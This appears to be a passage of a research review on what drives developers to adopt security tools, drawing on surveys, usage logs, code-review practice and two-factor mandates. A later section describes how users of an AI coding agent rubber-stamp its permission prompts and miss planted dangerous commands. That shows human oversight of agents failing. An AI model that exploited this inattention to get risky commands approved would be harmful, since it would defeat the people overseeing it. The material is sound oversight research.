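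Miller and colleagues, who interviewed pairs of teammates about AI coding tools, took unusual care over these problems. They identified frequent and infrequent users from logs rather than relying on how people described themselves. They didn't tell interviewees that a teammate was also taking part, and the interviewer wasn't on any of the teams that made the tools. They interviewed the infrequent user first, then asked the frequent user how they had dealt with the same obstacles. This helps distinguish obstacles that stop people from using the tools from those that everyone complains about.

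### Orders without support

The same interviews suggest that pressure from managers can backfire. When managers expected AI tools to speed up work but gave developers little help learning them, developers often lacked the time to build the skills that would have saved them time. Demonstrations on a team's own tasks could change how useful developers thought the tools were. Ordering engineers to use a safety tool could easily cause the same problem, since most safety tools don't even promise to save them time later.

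*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day meeting in September 2025 where ten security practitioners from eight companies discussed how to secure the outside components and build systems used to make software. Participants said that leaders can set expectations, but adoption lasts only when developers believe that security is worthwhile and that the company supports it. They also thought developers were more likely to adopt practices that fit into their existing work.

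This is compatible with the finding that developers use the tools their companies require. A mandate may be enough to get a scanner running, but continued use, and especially acting on its warnings, depends on whether developers think it is worth the trouble.

Participants also found that mock attacks on their own companies were a good way to get leaders' attention. These exercises partly solve the problem that prevention is invisible, because executives see what an attacker could have done. They may do less for the engineers who have to read the alerts, which participants complained were far too numerous.

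The organizers promised not to reveal who said what, which probably made people more candid. But the participants all came from companies actively engaged in software security, and the report doesn't give how many held each view. The report is better evidence of experienced practitioners' beliefs about mandates than of the effects of mandates.

### Reputation and pride in code review

Code review puts engineers' work in front of colleagues, so concern for reputation can affect their behavior. *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024), an interview study, found that engineers held themselves accountable mainly because of their own standards and professional reputation. They wanted colleagues to see them as "good" engineers, and they associated that image with the quality of their work. Shared expectations also made them feel they owed their peers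 the same care in return.

The study classes reputation as an intrinsic motive because interviewees connected it with pride and integrity. But reputation is also a social motive, because it depends on what other people think. An engineer who cares mainly about reputation will be most careful when a colleague is going to read the change, while one who takes pride in the work might check it twice even if nobody would ever read it.

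Concern for reputation can affect both the author and the reviewer of a code change. The author has a reason to find embarrassing mistakes before a colleague does, and might privately run a scanner to find them even if using scanners earns no prestige. Approving an obvious fault would make the reviewer look bad too, which is a reason to read carefully. The interviews make this account plausible, but they don't measure how many more faults engineers catch when their reputation is at stake.

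### When a language model reviews or writes the code

*Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025) compared how engineers respond to reviews from peers and from language models. When a model reviewed their code, engineers still felt responsible for it, but they held themselves to their own professional standards instead of answering to their peers.

That could make review better or worse. Some engineers found criticism from a model less upsetting, and accepted it as long as it improved their code. Someone who gets defensive with colleagues might therefore fix more faults when the criticism comes from a model. But an engineer who prepares carefully only to avoid embarrassment has less reason to prepare when the reviewer is a model. Engineers who volunteer to talk about code quality probably have higher standards than most, so the interviews may underestimate how much preparation would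 decline.

Reviewing code written by a model raises a different problem. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that reviewers can learn a human author's strengths and weaknesses, but that a model's abilities are uneven and harder to predict. A reviewer who knows that a colleague is careless about passwords, for example, can check for that. Review also serves as informal mentoring, and that benefit shrinks when a colleague has merely passed on what a model wrote. Participants at the 2025 summit worried that reliance on model output was weakening review, and said that some teams cared more about shipping quickly than about fully understanding their code.

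Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, studied code review at the Swedish company WirelessCar and had developers try two versions of an AI review assistant on real work. The developers preferred AI-led reviews overall, but this depended on how well the reviewer knew the code and how serious the change was. The company's reviewers had complained of constantly switching tasks and having too little information about the changes, and the assistant gathered relevant context for them.

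Reviewers might prefer AI-led review because it takes less effort, so their preference doesn't show that they catch more faults that way. A team could try to keep some of the social pressure by letting a model comment first and still requiring a named colleague to approve each change. This would work only if the colleague read the code itself and teammates could tell when they hadn't.

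## Surveys that rank the reasons for using security tools

Witschey and colleagues designed their survey to rank the reasons for using security tools, which interviews couldn't do. They took a questionnaire about why people adopt computer workstations, rewrote it to cover security tools, and added questions based on their own interviews. Developers rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They also reported whether they used security tools usually, occasionally, or never or almost never.

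The researchers tested 70 statements about possible reasons in a first round and found that 39 were associated with use. They then asked a second group of developers about only those 39, pooled the two sets of answers, and calculated an odds ratio for each statement. They counted anyone who used the tools at least occasionally as a user. The table gives the results for eight statements, first individually and then in a model that includes all 39.

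| Statement | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio in the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| I have seen what others do with security tools | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| My superiors expect me to use them | 4.37 | dropped |
| They make (or would make) my job easier | 3.62 | 2.91 |
| People here who use them have more prestige | 3.16 | dropped |
| Security tools analyze my software when it is built or tested | 2.97 | 2.67 |
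| Using them improves (or would improve) my image here | 2.23 | dropped |
| I would be embarrassed if my software were insecure | 1.68 | dropped |
| I work on software for which security is very important | 1.49 | dropped |

The bottom row surprised the researchers. If 20% of developers at one level of agreement use security tools, an odds ratio of 1.49 implies that about 27% of those one level higher do. The figure is about 53% when the statement is about having seen what others do with the tools. If the association is causal, letting developers watch a colleague run a scanner may increase adoption more than convincing them that their software needs protection.

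The exact order of the statements is much less certain. The paper gives no margins of error, but readers can work out rough ones from its p-values. For the statement about a developer's own image, the 95% interval is about 1.4 to 3.6, which includes the figure for prestige. The order also changes when the statements are ranked by how well each predicts use overall. Superiors' expectations then come first, narrowly ahead of seeing others use the tools, and automatic analysis ranks well above prestige.

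The odds ratio was 2.44 for frequently learning about security tools from other developers and 2.41 for frequently learning about them from managers, so the survey doesn't show that peers matter more than managers. Respondents trusted information about tools from managers as much as from other developers, although interviewees had trusted managers less than prominent developers they knew of online. One possible reason for the difference is that managers helped distribute the survey, and people who respond to a manager's request may think better of managers.

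### Who answered

In the first round of the survey, managers at 14 companies chose which developers would receive it. Few of these developers used security tools, so for the second round Witschey and colleagues used five mailing lists for users of such tools.

| Where respondents came from | Usually use tools | Occasionally | Never or almost never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 companies | 16 | 48 | 130 |
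| 5 mailing lists | 46 | 13 | 2 |

The companies supplied 130 of the 132 non-users, while the mailing lists supplied 46 of the 62 most frequent users. (The companies also supplied slightly more than half of all users, because most occasional users worked there.) Any difference between company developers and list subscribers could therefore look like a reason for using security tools.

This matters most for the statement at the top of the table, because people on a mailing list for users of a security tool read about what other users do with it. They have probably also sought out information about security tools, another statement with a high odds ratio (3.70). The results for both statements partly reflect how the researchers found these people.

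A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that, within each group, people who have seen others use the tools are no more likely to use them than people who haven't. Suppose also that 30% of company developers and 90% of list subscribers have seen others use them. Each company developer received only half of the survey, so the pooled data would contain about 97 company developers and 61 subscribers. Among those who had seen others use the tools, there would be about 63 users and 21 non-users. Among the rest, there would be about 28 users and 46 non-users. The odds ratio would be nearly 5, even though seeing others made no difference in either group. (This compares yes with no, whereas the survey's 4.46 is for a single step on a five-step scale, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

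Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because all 39 statements were associated with use among the company developers alone. But the paper doesn't give odds ratios for that group, so we don't know how much the odds ratio of 4.46 would change without the mailing-list respondents.

In the second round, which offered a $15 gift card to the first 50 participants from each list, the researchers also found evidence that computer programs had filled in many of the surveys. They removed the 313 responses completed in under five minutes, leaving 61, but this would not have caught fraudulent responses that took longer. If some of the remaining respondents falsely claimed to use security tools and agreed with whatever they read, they would have inflated almost every odds ratio.

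The results may show some sign of this. Users were more likely than non-users to agree that security is best emphasized at the final testing stage, though most guides to secure development recommend roughly the opposite. However, they were less likely to agree that security tools were not very visible in their organization, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything.

Nobody checked whether respondents used the tools they claimed to use. For *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools Straight Out of the Box?*, Bennett, Hall and colleagues (2024) asked 1,263 people how they looked for vulnerabilities, then gave them a list of tools, some of which didn't exist. Of the 286 people who said they used static analysis for security, 82 also claimed to have used an invented tool. Almost all respondents came from Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research,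 where exaggerating one's skills can bring in more work. Developers at the 14 companies had less reason to lie, since they were offered only a chance to win one of two $100 gift cards.

The definition of use also favors the statement that security tools analyze one's software when it is built or tested. Developers whose code was scanned automatically could count as frequent users, so agreeing with this statement is almost the same as reporting frequent use and should predict it.

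### When the reasons compete

The odds ratios for single statements partly measure the same influences. A company that expects developers to use scanners probably also trains them, runs scans automatically and has more scanner users for newcomers to watch. To separate these influences, Witschey and colleagues put all 39 statements into one model, along with each person's role and experience. They removed items one at a time as long as this improved the model's score on a measure that rewards accuracy and penalizes complexity, which left twelve statements. Each statement's odds ratio compares people who gave the same answers to the other eleven.

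Seeing others use the tools was still the strongest predictor, followed by the belief that they make the job easier and by automatic analysis. Actively seeking information about tools, frequent training in software security and learning about tools from managers also remained significant. Prestige, image and embarrassment were no longer significant.

A statement can drop out of the model because it has no influence or because other statements already carry the same information, so prestige may still matter even though it dropped out. Superiors' expectations dropped out too, despite having the second-highest odds ratio of all 39 statements. This was probably because they added little information once the model included automatic analysis, which is one way for superiors to get what they expect.

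Suppose developers who admire scanner users ask to watch them work, and start using a scanner after watching. Prestige would then cause adoption, but only by getting people to watch, so a combined model that already includes who has watched would drop prestige. It would also drop prestige if the admiration had no effect, and developers simply saw and admired scanners more at companies where many people used them. Praising scanner users would increase adoption in the first case but not the second, and a company couldn't use the combined model to find out which case it is in.

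The single-statement results don't settle the matter either. The prestige statement is about other people's standing, while the image statement is about what a developer would personally gain. If developers use security tools to improve their own standing, the image statement should measure that motive better, but it has the lower odds ratio. The difference could be due to chance, or it could arise because people readily say their colleagues have prestige but don't like to admit wanting it themselves.

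Missing answers make the combined model even less reliable. The company developers each saw only half of the survey, and some respondents skipped questions or chose "don't know". The researchers filled each gap with the median answer to that statement. Only 128 people gave a usable answer about prestige, but 255 said how often they used security tools. If the model included all 255, about half of its prestige scores were filled in. Those developers would all have received the same score, whether their company admired or mocked people who use the tools, which would tend to hide any effect of prestige. However, the statement about seeing others use the tools had almost as many gaps, and it stayed in the model.

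One result looks like a product of these gaps. Finding it easy to observe others using security tools had an odds ratio of 3.36 on its own but 0.34 in the combined model, which would suggest that easy observation discourages adoption. The researchers suggest that developers might be keener to adopt a tool if they had to overcome obstacles to discover it. But when they tried a smaller model with only the two statements about observing others and no filled-in answers, the negative effect shrank and was no longer significant. They concluded that they couldn't rule out the filled-in answers as its cause.

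The sample was also small for a model of this size, with 123 users for 39 statements, or about three users per statement. A slightly different sample could easily have changed which statements stayed in the model. The p-values imply an interval of roughly 1.7 to 8 for seeing others use the tools, 1.4 to 6 for making the job easier and 1.4 to 5 for automatic analysis. These intervals overlap so much that the order of the three reasons means little. They are probably also too narrow, because they don't account for how the researchers selected the statements.

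In the NC State University press release *Researchers Tackle Issues Surrounding Security Tools for Software Developers*, Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, named "peer influence and corporate culture" as the two factors most strongly associated with using security tools. "Peer influence" overstates the finding, because the developers had agreed only that they had seen what others do with security tools. Some may have learned that the tools worked, some may have felt left behind, and some may have taken an interest in what others do only after installing a scanner of their own.

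### The reasons developers give

Bennett and colleagues found that 204 of the 1,003 people who passed their check used static analysis for security, while 772 reviewed code manually to find vulnerabilities. They then asked 175 of the 204 why they used the tools. The most common reason was that the tools were good at detecting vulnerabilities (78%), followed by convenience (57%), encouragement from an employer (49%), company policy (42%) and encouragement from colleagues (29%).

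Usefulness comes first and coworkers last here, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Witschey and colleagues, because the two surveys address different questions. Bennett and colleagues put this question only to users, so their percentages can't show what separates users from non-users. They also didn't offer prestige or having seen a coworker use the tool as possible answers. A developer who copied a coworker three years ago and has found the tool helpful since could truthfully tick only "good at detecting vulnerabilities".

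The same problem affects their evidence on false alarms. They asked developers who had changed their tools' settings to rank six reasons for doing so. Sixty-six developers ranked detecting more vulnerabilities first or second, while only 16 ranked reducing warnings that high. This suggests that false alarms are a smaller problem than the interviews imply, at least for current users, but developers who had given up on scanners because of false alarms would have been much less likely to reach this part of the survey.

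In *Think secure from the beginning*, Assal and Chiasson (2019) surveyed 123 developers in Canada and the United States about security more broadly, offering them 21 ways to complete the sentence "I care about security because...". They grouped most of the answers into four kinds of motive. Developers agreed most with reasons expressing a personal commitment to security, such as caring about their users or seeing security as their own responsibility. They agreed least with rewards, which covered money, career growth and recognition.

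The low score for recognition is hard to interpret as evidence against prestige because of the statement's wording, which was that the developer's efforts towards security are recognized. A developer who would work hard for recognition but has never received any can't honestly agree with that. Respondents could choose "not applicable", but some who got no recognition probably disagreed instead. The low score may therefore mean that companies rarely reward security work, rather than that rewards wouldn't motivate developers. People also like to say that they act on principle, although the survey's anonymity should have reduced the pressure to do so.

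Caring about security came top in this survey, whereas Witschey and colleagues found that statements about its importance were among the weakest predictors of tool use. Both findings can be correct. If 90% of scanner users and 90% of non-users care about their customers' security, caring will rank near the top of any list of motives, but it will have an odds ratio of 1 because it doesn't distinguish the two groups.

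Assal and Chiasson also gave developers 29 possible reasons for putting security off. Most respondents rejected most of them. The most commonly accepted reason was having no formal process for security, followed by not knowing of tools that could analyze their code. Colleagues might help with the second problem, since a developer has to hear of a scanner before adopting it. Few respondents said that their colleagues had viewed them negatively for pushing security, or that the available tools weren't useful. The list didn't include false alarms, however, so the survey doesn't measure how that kind of friction compares with the other reasons.

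The survey also listed 16 strategies for handling security, and developers agreed most with getting help from others who had worked on similar issues. This social influence on security work has little to do with prestige or conformity. For example, a developer who doesn't understand a scanner's warning may keep using the scanner if a colleague can explain it.

### Whether developers see security as their work

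The clearest sign that some developers don't consider security part of their job comes from open-source software, where anyone can read the code and many people contribute without pay. Nagle, Wheeler and colleagues (2020), in *Report on the 2020 FOSS Contributor Survey*, analyzed answers from 1,196 contributors, many of them to the most widely used projects. Contributors spent an average of 2.27% of their open-source time responding to security issues, and wanted to raise that share by only 0.06 percentage points. For someone who contributes ten hours a week, that is about 14 minutes, and 22 seconds more. (The translators of the report's Japanese edition note that its appendix gives 2.83% and 0.43 points instead, which would still be very little.)

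Some contributors linked their reluctance to their identity. One called security "a soul-withering chore" that should be left to lawyers and "process freaks", adding, "I am an application developer." Another found it unbearably boring. A less noisy scanner might reduce the boredom, but it wouldn't change the first contributor's view that security is someone else's job.

The same contributors still wanted their projects to be secure. When Nagle and colleagues asked them what outside help would most benefit their projects, popular answers included security fixes, free security audits and easy ways to add security tools to the automated checks that run on new code. The contributors seem to have wanted the results of security work without doing much of it. If so, a scanner that runs by default should suit them much better than one each contributor has to remember to run, though they may still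 resent having to act on its warnings.

These figures probably understate how much contributors do for security. Respondents divided their time among categories such as writing new code, improving existing features and responding to security issues. Someone who wrote a new feature carefully enough to prevent a break-in would have recorded that time as new code. Assal and Chiasson asked what share of a team's whole development effort went to security. The average answer was 19%, although half of the respondents said 10% or less.

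Training may also shape what developers think of as their job. About 86% of the open-source contributors had formal training in software development, but only 40% had any in developing secure software. Someone who learned to program without hearing much about security could easily see it as a separate profession.

Peer recognition did not seem to be a major motive for these contributors. When asked to rank ten reasons for contributing to open-source software, 38 people put recognition from peers in their top three and 216 put it in their bottom three. By comparison, 278 people put needing a particular feature or fix in their top three, and 276 put enjoying learning there. The question covered contributions of all kinds, so the answers don't show whether recognition could persuade contributors to do the security work they dislike. The report's recommendations nevertheless include badges for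 secure projects and a request that respected contributors promote security.

Developers in a newer survey were much more positive about security. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2025), in *ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL*, surveyed 863 developers who worked in organizations. About 65% reported a lot or a great deal of interest in developing secure software, and only 10% disliked the challenge of coding securely. The researchers recruited mainly by promoting the survey in online developer communities, and people who hate security would probably have been less willing to fill it in. They didn't study which reasons predict the use of security tools, so the survey doesn't replicate the work by Witschey and colleagues.

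Ryan and colleagues asked respondents which aspects of software security were most important. Protecting data was chosen by 83% and preventing vulnerabilities by 80%. Having a good personal reputation for security was included by 25%, a substantial minority for a motive that people may be reluctant to admit.

The survey's title is one developer's answer when asked whether a security breach at work had led to lasting improvement. Of the developers who had experienced a breach in their own code, almost half said it had affected how much they prioritized security only for a short time or not at all, even though a breach makes the harm that safety tools prevent very visible. Assal and Chiasson's results were more hopeful. Of 43 developers whose software had had a security problem, 79% reported a lasting increase in their own awareness and concern. But people can stay concerned without changing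 what they do, especially if their managers don't give them time. One respondent to the 2025 survey wrote that they hadn't been allowed time to prioritize security after a breach.

Ryan and colleagues also compared developers' attitudes with how many of 12 common security practices their organizations followed. Developers' interest in security correlated only weakly with the number of practices (0.20). A measure of the working environment, which included whether the team prioritized security and whether security tools were available, correlated more strongly (0.63). Some of that stronger correlation is to be expected, since the working environment and the number of practices both describe the same organization. But the weak correlation with interest suggests that many developers who care about security work in organizations that do little about it.

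## Records of what engineers actually use

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied how engineers at Microsoft used Copilot CLI, an AI coding agent that is run by typing commands into a terminal. They followed tens of thousands of engineers from January 5 to April 29, 2026. The company logged who opened the tool and when, so the researchers didn't have to rely on anyone's memory or honesty.

### Who tried Microsoft's coding agent

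The researchers' data had one row per engineer per week, ending with the week the engineer first opened Copilot CLI. They calculated how the odds of first use in a given week depended on what the engineer's colleagues had done in the previous 14 days. They left out engineers with access to Claude Code, a rival agent made by Anthropic, because those engineers faced a different choice.

The researchers measured peer exposure in three ways. The first was the share of an engineer's review partners who had used Copilot CLI, where review partners were people who had exchanged at least three code reviews with the engineer in the 13 weeks before the rollout. The second was the share of users among everyone under the same second-level manager (the manager's manager). The third was whether the engineer's direct manager had used it.

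The analysis compared engineers in the same week and the same broad division, so a holiday or an enthusiastic division head can't explain the results. It also adjusted for seniority, years at Microsoft, how many code changes each engineer had been submitting, and how often they had used the older Copilot in their code editor.

| Engineers compared | Odds of first use | Odds of retention |
|---|---|---|
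| Over a quarter of colleagues under the same second-level manager used it, against none | 216% higher | 66% higher |
| Direct manager used it, against didn't | 82% higher | 22% higher |
| A quarter or more of review partners used it, against none | 54% higher | rose similarly |
| Used Copilot in the code editor on more than 60 days, against never | 83% higher | 12–15% lower |
| Created two or more code changes a week, against none | 34% higher | 31% higher |

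The odds of first use are weekly, so small differences add up. Suppose 2% of engineers with no exposed colleagues try the agent each week. Odds 216% higher would raise that to about 6%. After 16 weeks at these rates, 28% of the first group and 63% of the second would have tried it.

Peer exposure generally predicted first use more strongly than retention. Similarly, social pressure predicted whether people would start using Windows but not whether they would continue. Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that retention is "substantially behavioral", meaning it depends on how engineers work. But the largest retention figure in the table is 66%, for colleagues under the same second-level manager, which is about twice the figure for the busiest coders.

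The study can't show that peers matter more than friction, because it didn't measure friction and everyone was deciding whether to use the same program with much the same setup.

### Peers or shared circumstances?

Murphy-Hill and colleagues say they can't separate peer influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with each other. A manager's use of the agent is similarly hard to interpret, because the manager may be setting an example or may be telling the team to use it.

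The results allow a rough check of whether engineers adopted the agent mainly because they saw colleagues working with it. If they did, adoption by review partners should be a better predictor than adoption by people under the same second-level manager, because review partners regularly read each other's code and many people under the same manager never do. It was a much weaker predictor, which suggests that shared management or shared work explains part of the association.

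This check has two weaknesses. A code review shows the finished code but not necessarily the tool that produced it, so engineers may learn more about Copilot CLI from a team meeting or a chat channel. The groups also differ in size. An engineer with four review partners reaches the top level of exposure when one of them tries the agent, but an engineer in a group of 60 reaches it only when more than 15 people do.

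The researchers recommend that companies make colleagues' use of such agents visible. That would work if engineers influence each other, but would do much less if a shared manager explains the pattern. They disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns the maker of Copilot CLI.

### Would a scanner spread the same way?

Engineers benefit quickly from using Copilot CLI. Those who started using an agent in the first week of the rollout later merged about 24% more code changes than the researchers estimated they would have otherwise. Colleagues can see that output, and some of it helps them directly. For example, one engineer described using the agent to create tools for the whole team.

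An engineer who runs a security scanner has much less to show for it than one who uses a coding agent, and seeing the scanner delay a release could discourage colleagues from using it. But engineers can't easily learn from experience whether a preventive tool works, so they may rely more on colleagues' opinions about such tools than about coding agents.

The closest comparison comes from npm, the main public collection of reusable JavaScript code. *Heard It through the Gitvine* (Lamba, Trockman and colleagues, 2020) tracked 12 quality-assurance tools as they spread among npm packages. Some test every change automatically, some measure how much of the code the tests cover, and some flag outdated dependencies (outside code that a package relies on). The researchers dated each adoption by when a project added the tool's badge to its front page. A badge is a small image that reports the tool's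 results.

Projects were more likely to adopt a tool if they shared contributors with projects that already used it. Adoption was more strongly linked to shared contributors than to projects relying on each other's code, so tools meant to catch faults can also spread through social connections. But a shared contributor who likes a tool might simply install it on both projects without persuading anyone else to use it.

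### What public badges reveal

Badges also advertise good practice to strangers. *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) found them on 46% of 294,941 npm packages. The paper distinguishes badges that display the result of an automatic check, such as whether the latest tests passed, from badges that only state something, such as that contributions are welcome. Anyone can add the second kind, but getting a good result on the first takes work.

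Badges backed by checks were the more reliable guide. Packages that displayed test results or test coverage had larger test suites, and outsiders who proposed changes to them included more tests. When a package added a badge for tracking dependencies, its dependencies became more up to date. That improvement lasted, though other effects didn't always. Maintainers who care about tests might both write more of them and add the badge, so the badge may reflect good testing habits rather than cause them.

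Badges seem to impress the maintainers who display them more than the contributors they are meant for. In a survey, 88% of 32 maintainers agreed that badges indicate a project's quality, compared with 53% of 57 contributors. Most of the contributors said badges didn't affect whether they contributed to a package.

Security badges were rare. Only 0.3% of packages displayed one from Snyk, which tracks known vulnerabilities, while about 31.5% displayed a badge from Travis CI, a testing service. Some projects may have run Snyk without displaying its badge. Maintainers have little reason to display a badge that reports bad news, so public badges reveal more about projects with good results than about those that most need a safety tool.

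### Warnings that developers fix

The strongest evidence about friction comes from companies that changed how a tool delivered its warnings. When Facebook moved Infer's warnings from a separate list into code review, the fix rate rose from almost zero to over 70%, though some of that improvement may have come from colleagues being able to see the warnings. Google's experience with FindBugs helps show whether that visibility is enough to get engineers to fix them.

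According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), in 2006 Google began running FindBugs on all its code every night and posting the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers took part in a companywide week of fixing the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but only 640 were fixed, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the faults were real but not important enough to fix.

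Google then posted FindBugs warnings in code review, where colleagues could see them, but this also failed and Google dropped it in 2011. False alarms made developers lose confidence in the tool, and people on the same project saw different warnings because each could customize the settings. Showing warnings to colleagues is evidently not enough if the warnings are poor.

Google had more success with the compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. Developers ignored compiler warnings, so Google turned selected checks into errors that stopped the code from compiling. Before switching on each check, the engineers responsible for it fixed every existing case across the company's code. An engineer who triggers such an error must fix it to continue, but can do so before any colleague sees the code, so this method depends on compulsion rather than embarrassment.

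When Google later returned to posting warnings in code review, it set a limit on false alarms. It counted a warning as an "effective false positive" if developers saw it and took no positive action, even if the warning was correct. Checks in the compiler could produce none of these, and checks in code review had to stay below 10%. Developers could click "Not useful" on any warning, and if a checker drew too many of these clicks, Google disabled it until its authors improved it. (The 10% limit was a somewhat arbitrary choice at first, but seemed to suit developers.)

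One check shows why the definition includes correct warnings. It flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function, and about once a week a developer complained that it was wrong. The check was right every time, because the developers were using formatting codes that the function didn't support. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain this.

By January 2018, reviewers at Google were clicking "Please fix" on warnings more than 5,000 times a day, compared with about 250 "Not useful" clicks. This success was partly social, because a reviewer who clicks "Please fix" turns an automatic warning into a colleague's request, and reviewers usually withhold approval until the author has dealt with it. The Google article also suggests that authors are more receptive during review because they are "preparing their code to be seen". Google's records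 don't separate the effect of friction from that of social pressure, but they suggest that noisy warnings can outweigh any social pressure from code review.

Google says its managers typically don't require engineers to use static analysis. But the tools run by default, and engineers can't opt out of compiler errors.

How many false alarms people will tolerate also depends on whose job it is to read them. Facebook accepts more false alarms from Zoncolan, its security scanner, than from tools that look for crashes. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* explains that Zoncolan can send its warnings about a proposed change to a security engineer, who decides whether to comment on the change. People act on more than 80% of Zoncolan's reports, and it detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs. Specialists who see this work as their own may tolerate a number of false alarms that would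 make other engineers stop using a tool.

Sometimes engineers ask for a safety tool. A Facebook team was developing an analysis to find errors that occur when parts of a program run at the same time. Engineers on the Android app heard about it just as they were about to restructure hundreds of pieces of code in a way that could introduce such errors. They asked for the tool before it was ready, and its developers released a simpler version early. The Android engineers learned about the tool by word of mouth, but they wanted it because of the upcoming restructuring.

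### Compulsory two-factor login

Two-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app or a physical security key. It protects a developer's account, and therefore everyone who installs that developer's code, from an attacker who has stolen the password. GitHub hosts code for millions of developers and owns npm. In May 2022, in *Software security starts with the developer*, GitHub reported that only about 16.5% of its active users and 6.44% of npm users had chosen to use two-factor login. GitHub also announced that everyone who contributed code would have to use it by the end of 2023.

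GitHub began enforcing its two-factor authentication (2FA) requirement in March 2023. It gave selected contributors 45 days to enroll and let them postpone for up to another week before it restricted their access, according to *Raising the bar for software security* (2023). GitHub reported in *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 enrolled.

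The 16.5% and 95% figures describe different groups, so they don't show a rise from one to the other. GitHub started with contributors whose accounts could do the most damage, and these people may have been more willing than most to secure their accounts. Among all active contributors, including people not yet subject to the requirement, the number using two-factor login rose by 54%. If 16.5% of them had used it beforehand, that would bring the share to only about 25%. Even so, few voluntary campaigns would be likely to get 95% of any group of developers to adopt a security measure within a year.

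GitHub also reduced friction by redesigning the setup process and checking 28 days later that people's settings still worked. Support requests about two-factor login fell by a third even as more people used it. The 95% therefore reflects both a mandate and an easier tool, and the figures can't show how much each contributed.

PyPI, the main public collection of Python code, introduced a similar rule in stages. In July 2022 it announced the requirement for maintainers of the most-downloaded 1% of projects, and in May 2023 it extended this to everyone who maintained a project. PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024) reports that more than 140,000 people had enabled two-factor login by August 2024. That was about one in six of all accounts, but about 80% of the people who had logged in since January. The remaining 20% couldn't do anything on the site until they enrolled. A mandate's measured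 success can therefore depend heavily on whether inactive accounts are counted.

A mandate can also leave people using the weaker of two permitted methods. A fake login page can capture a typed code, but a security key resists this kind of phishing. PyPI (2025) reported that just over 52% of active users had a phishing-resistant method. It had also begun asking people who log in with codes to confirm some logins by email, which makes codes more secure but less convenient.

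### Why some maintainers objected

The first PyPI rule angered some maintainers, although many of them had nothing against two-factor login. Ronacher (2022), in *Congratulations*, called it sensible but objected to the principle. He argued that his package had become "critical" because other people used it, not because he had chosen it, and that PyPI was now adding duties to work he already did in his own time. He feared that stricter rules would follow, and preferred that the companies using such packages pay for checking them.

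TechTarget's *PyPI phishing renews call for mandatory 2FA, package signing* reproduces a post in which another maintainer described getting around the rule by deleting a package called atomicwrites and uploading a new version, so that it would no longer count as critical. A widely used testing tool depended on atomicwrites, so the deletion risked breaking many other people's tests. PyPI later restored the package at the maintainer's request.

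These objections are mainly about professional identity. The maintainers saw themselves as volunteers sharing their work, and the rule treated them more like suppliers with obligations to customers. A quicker login wouldn't have satisfied them. In *Stop Allowing deleting things from PyPI?*, a discussion of a later proposal, a maintainer of several critical packages similarly worried that developers would see such rules as taking power from maintainers to help corporations that don't pay them.

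*Yes, I have opinions on your open source contributions*, a reply to Ronacher by a longtime developer of the web framework Django, argues that publishing code is a social activity and brings responsibilities. It adds that maintainers also benefit, because a successful project can lead to jobs and speaking invitations. PyPI (2023) said that individual developers may need protection more than companies do, since individuals can't hire staff to check their dependencies or clean up after an attack. It acknowledged that some people had responded to the first rule by distributing their code elsewhere.

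Two-factor login is unusually easy to enforce because a developer sets it up once and the site can check for it at every login. A company can also force an engineer to open a scanner's report, but it can't as easily check whether the engineer has thought about the findings.

### Approving without looking

People can use a safety tool constantly without paying much attention to it, as a coding agent's permission prompts show. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve commands before it ran them. Anyone who clicked "approve" was using the safety procedure as designed, so usage records would show nearly perfect adoption.

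Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the program to stop asking about certain commands.

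People can approve almost every command and still be paying attention. If one command in 500 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user will approve 99.8% of commands. Anthropic therefore tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. They also worked in a test environment, where they might have been less careful than with their own code. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to emphasize how badly people did. Still, the failure rate is so high that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

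Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition probably wore down their attention, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Unlike a false alarm from a scanner, a prompt isn't a warning that something is wrong, but users still learn that reading it is a waste of time if nearly every command is harmless.

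Users were much more selective about Claude Code's plans for the work, rejecting 39% of them. A plan affects what code they get, so they have a reason to read it even if they aren't thinking about safety. Many rejections may have been about taste rather than risk. Listing dangerous steps in the plan might get more people to notice them, but an agent can't always predict which commands it will need.

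## Experiments on peer influence, publicity and recognition

Microsoft's logs couldn't show whether engineers copied their colleagues, because nobody had deliberately changed what the colleagues did. An experiment can test for copying by making such a change, and a sudden change to a workplace or website sometimes works nearly as well. Few studies of either kind cover both professional engineers and safety tools, so the best evidence comes from studies of ordinary programming tools, Facebook users and AI agents.

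### Google's restroom newsletter

Since May 2006, developers at Google have posted a one-page newsletter, *Testing on the Toilet*, in the company's restrooms. Each issue describes a tool or programming practice and stays up for about a week. Murphy-Hill, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied 12 of these tools in *Do Developers Discover New Tools On The Toilet?*, using six years of logs to find out whether the newsletter got developers to use them.

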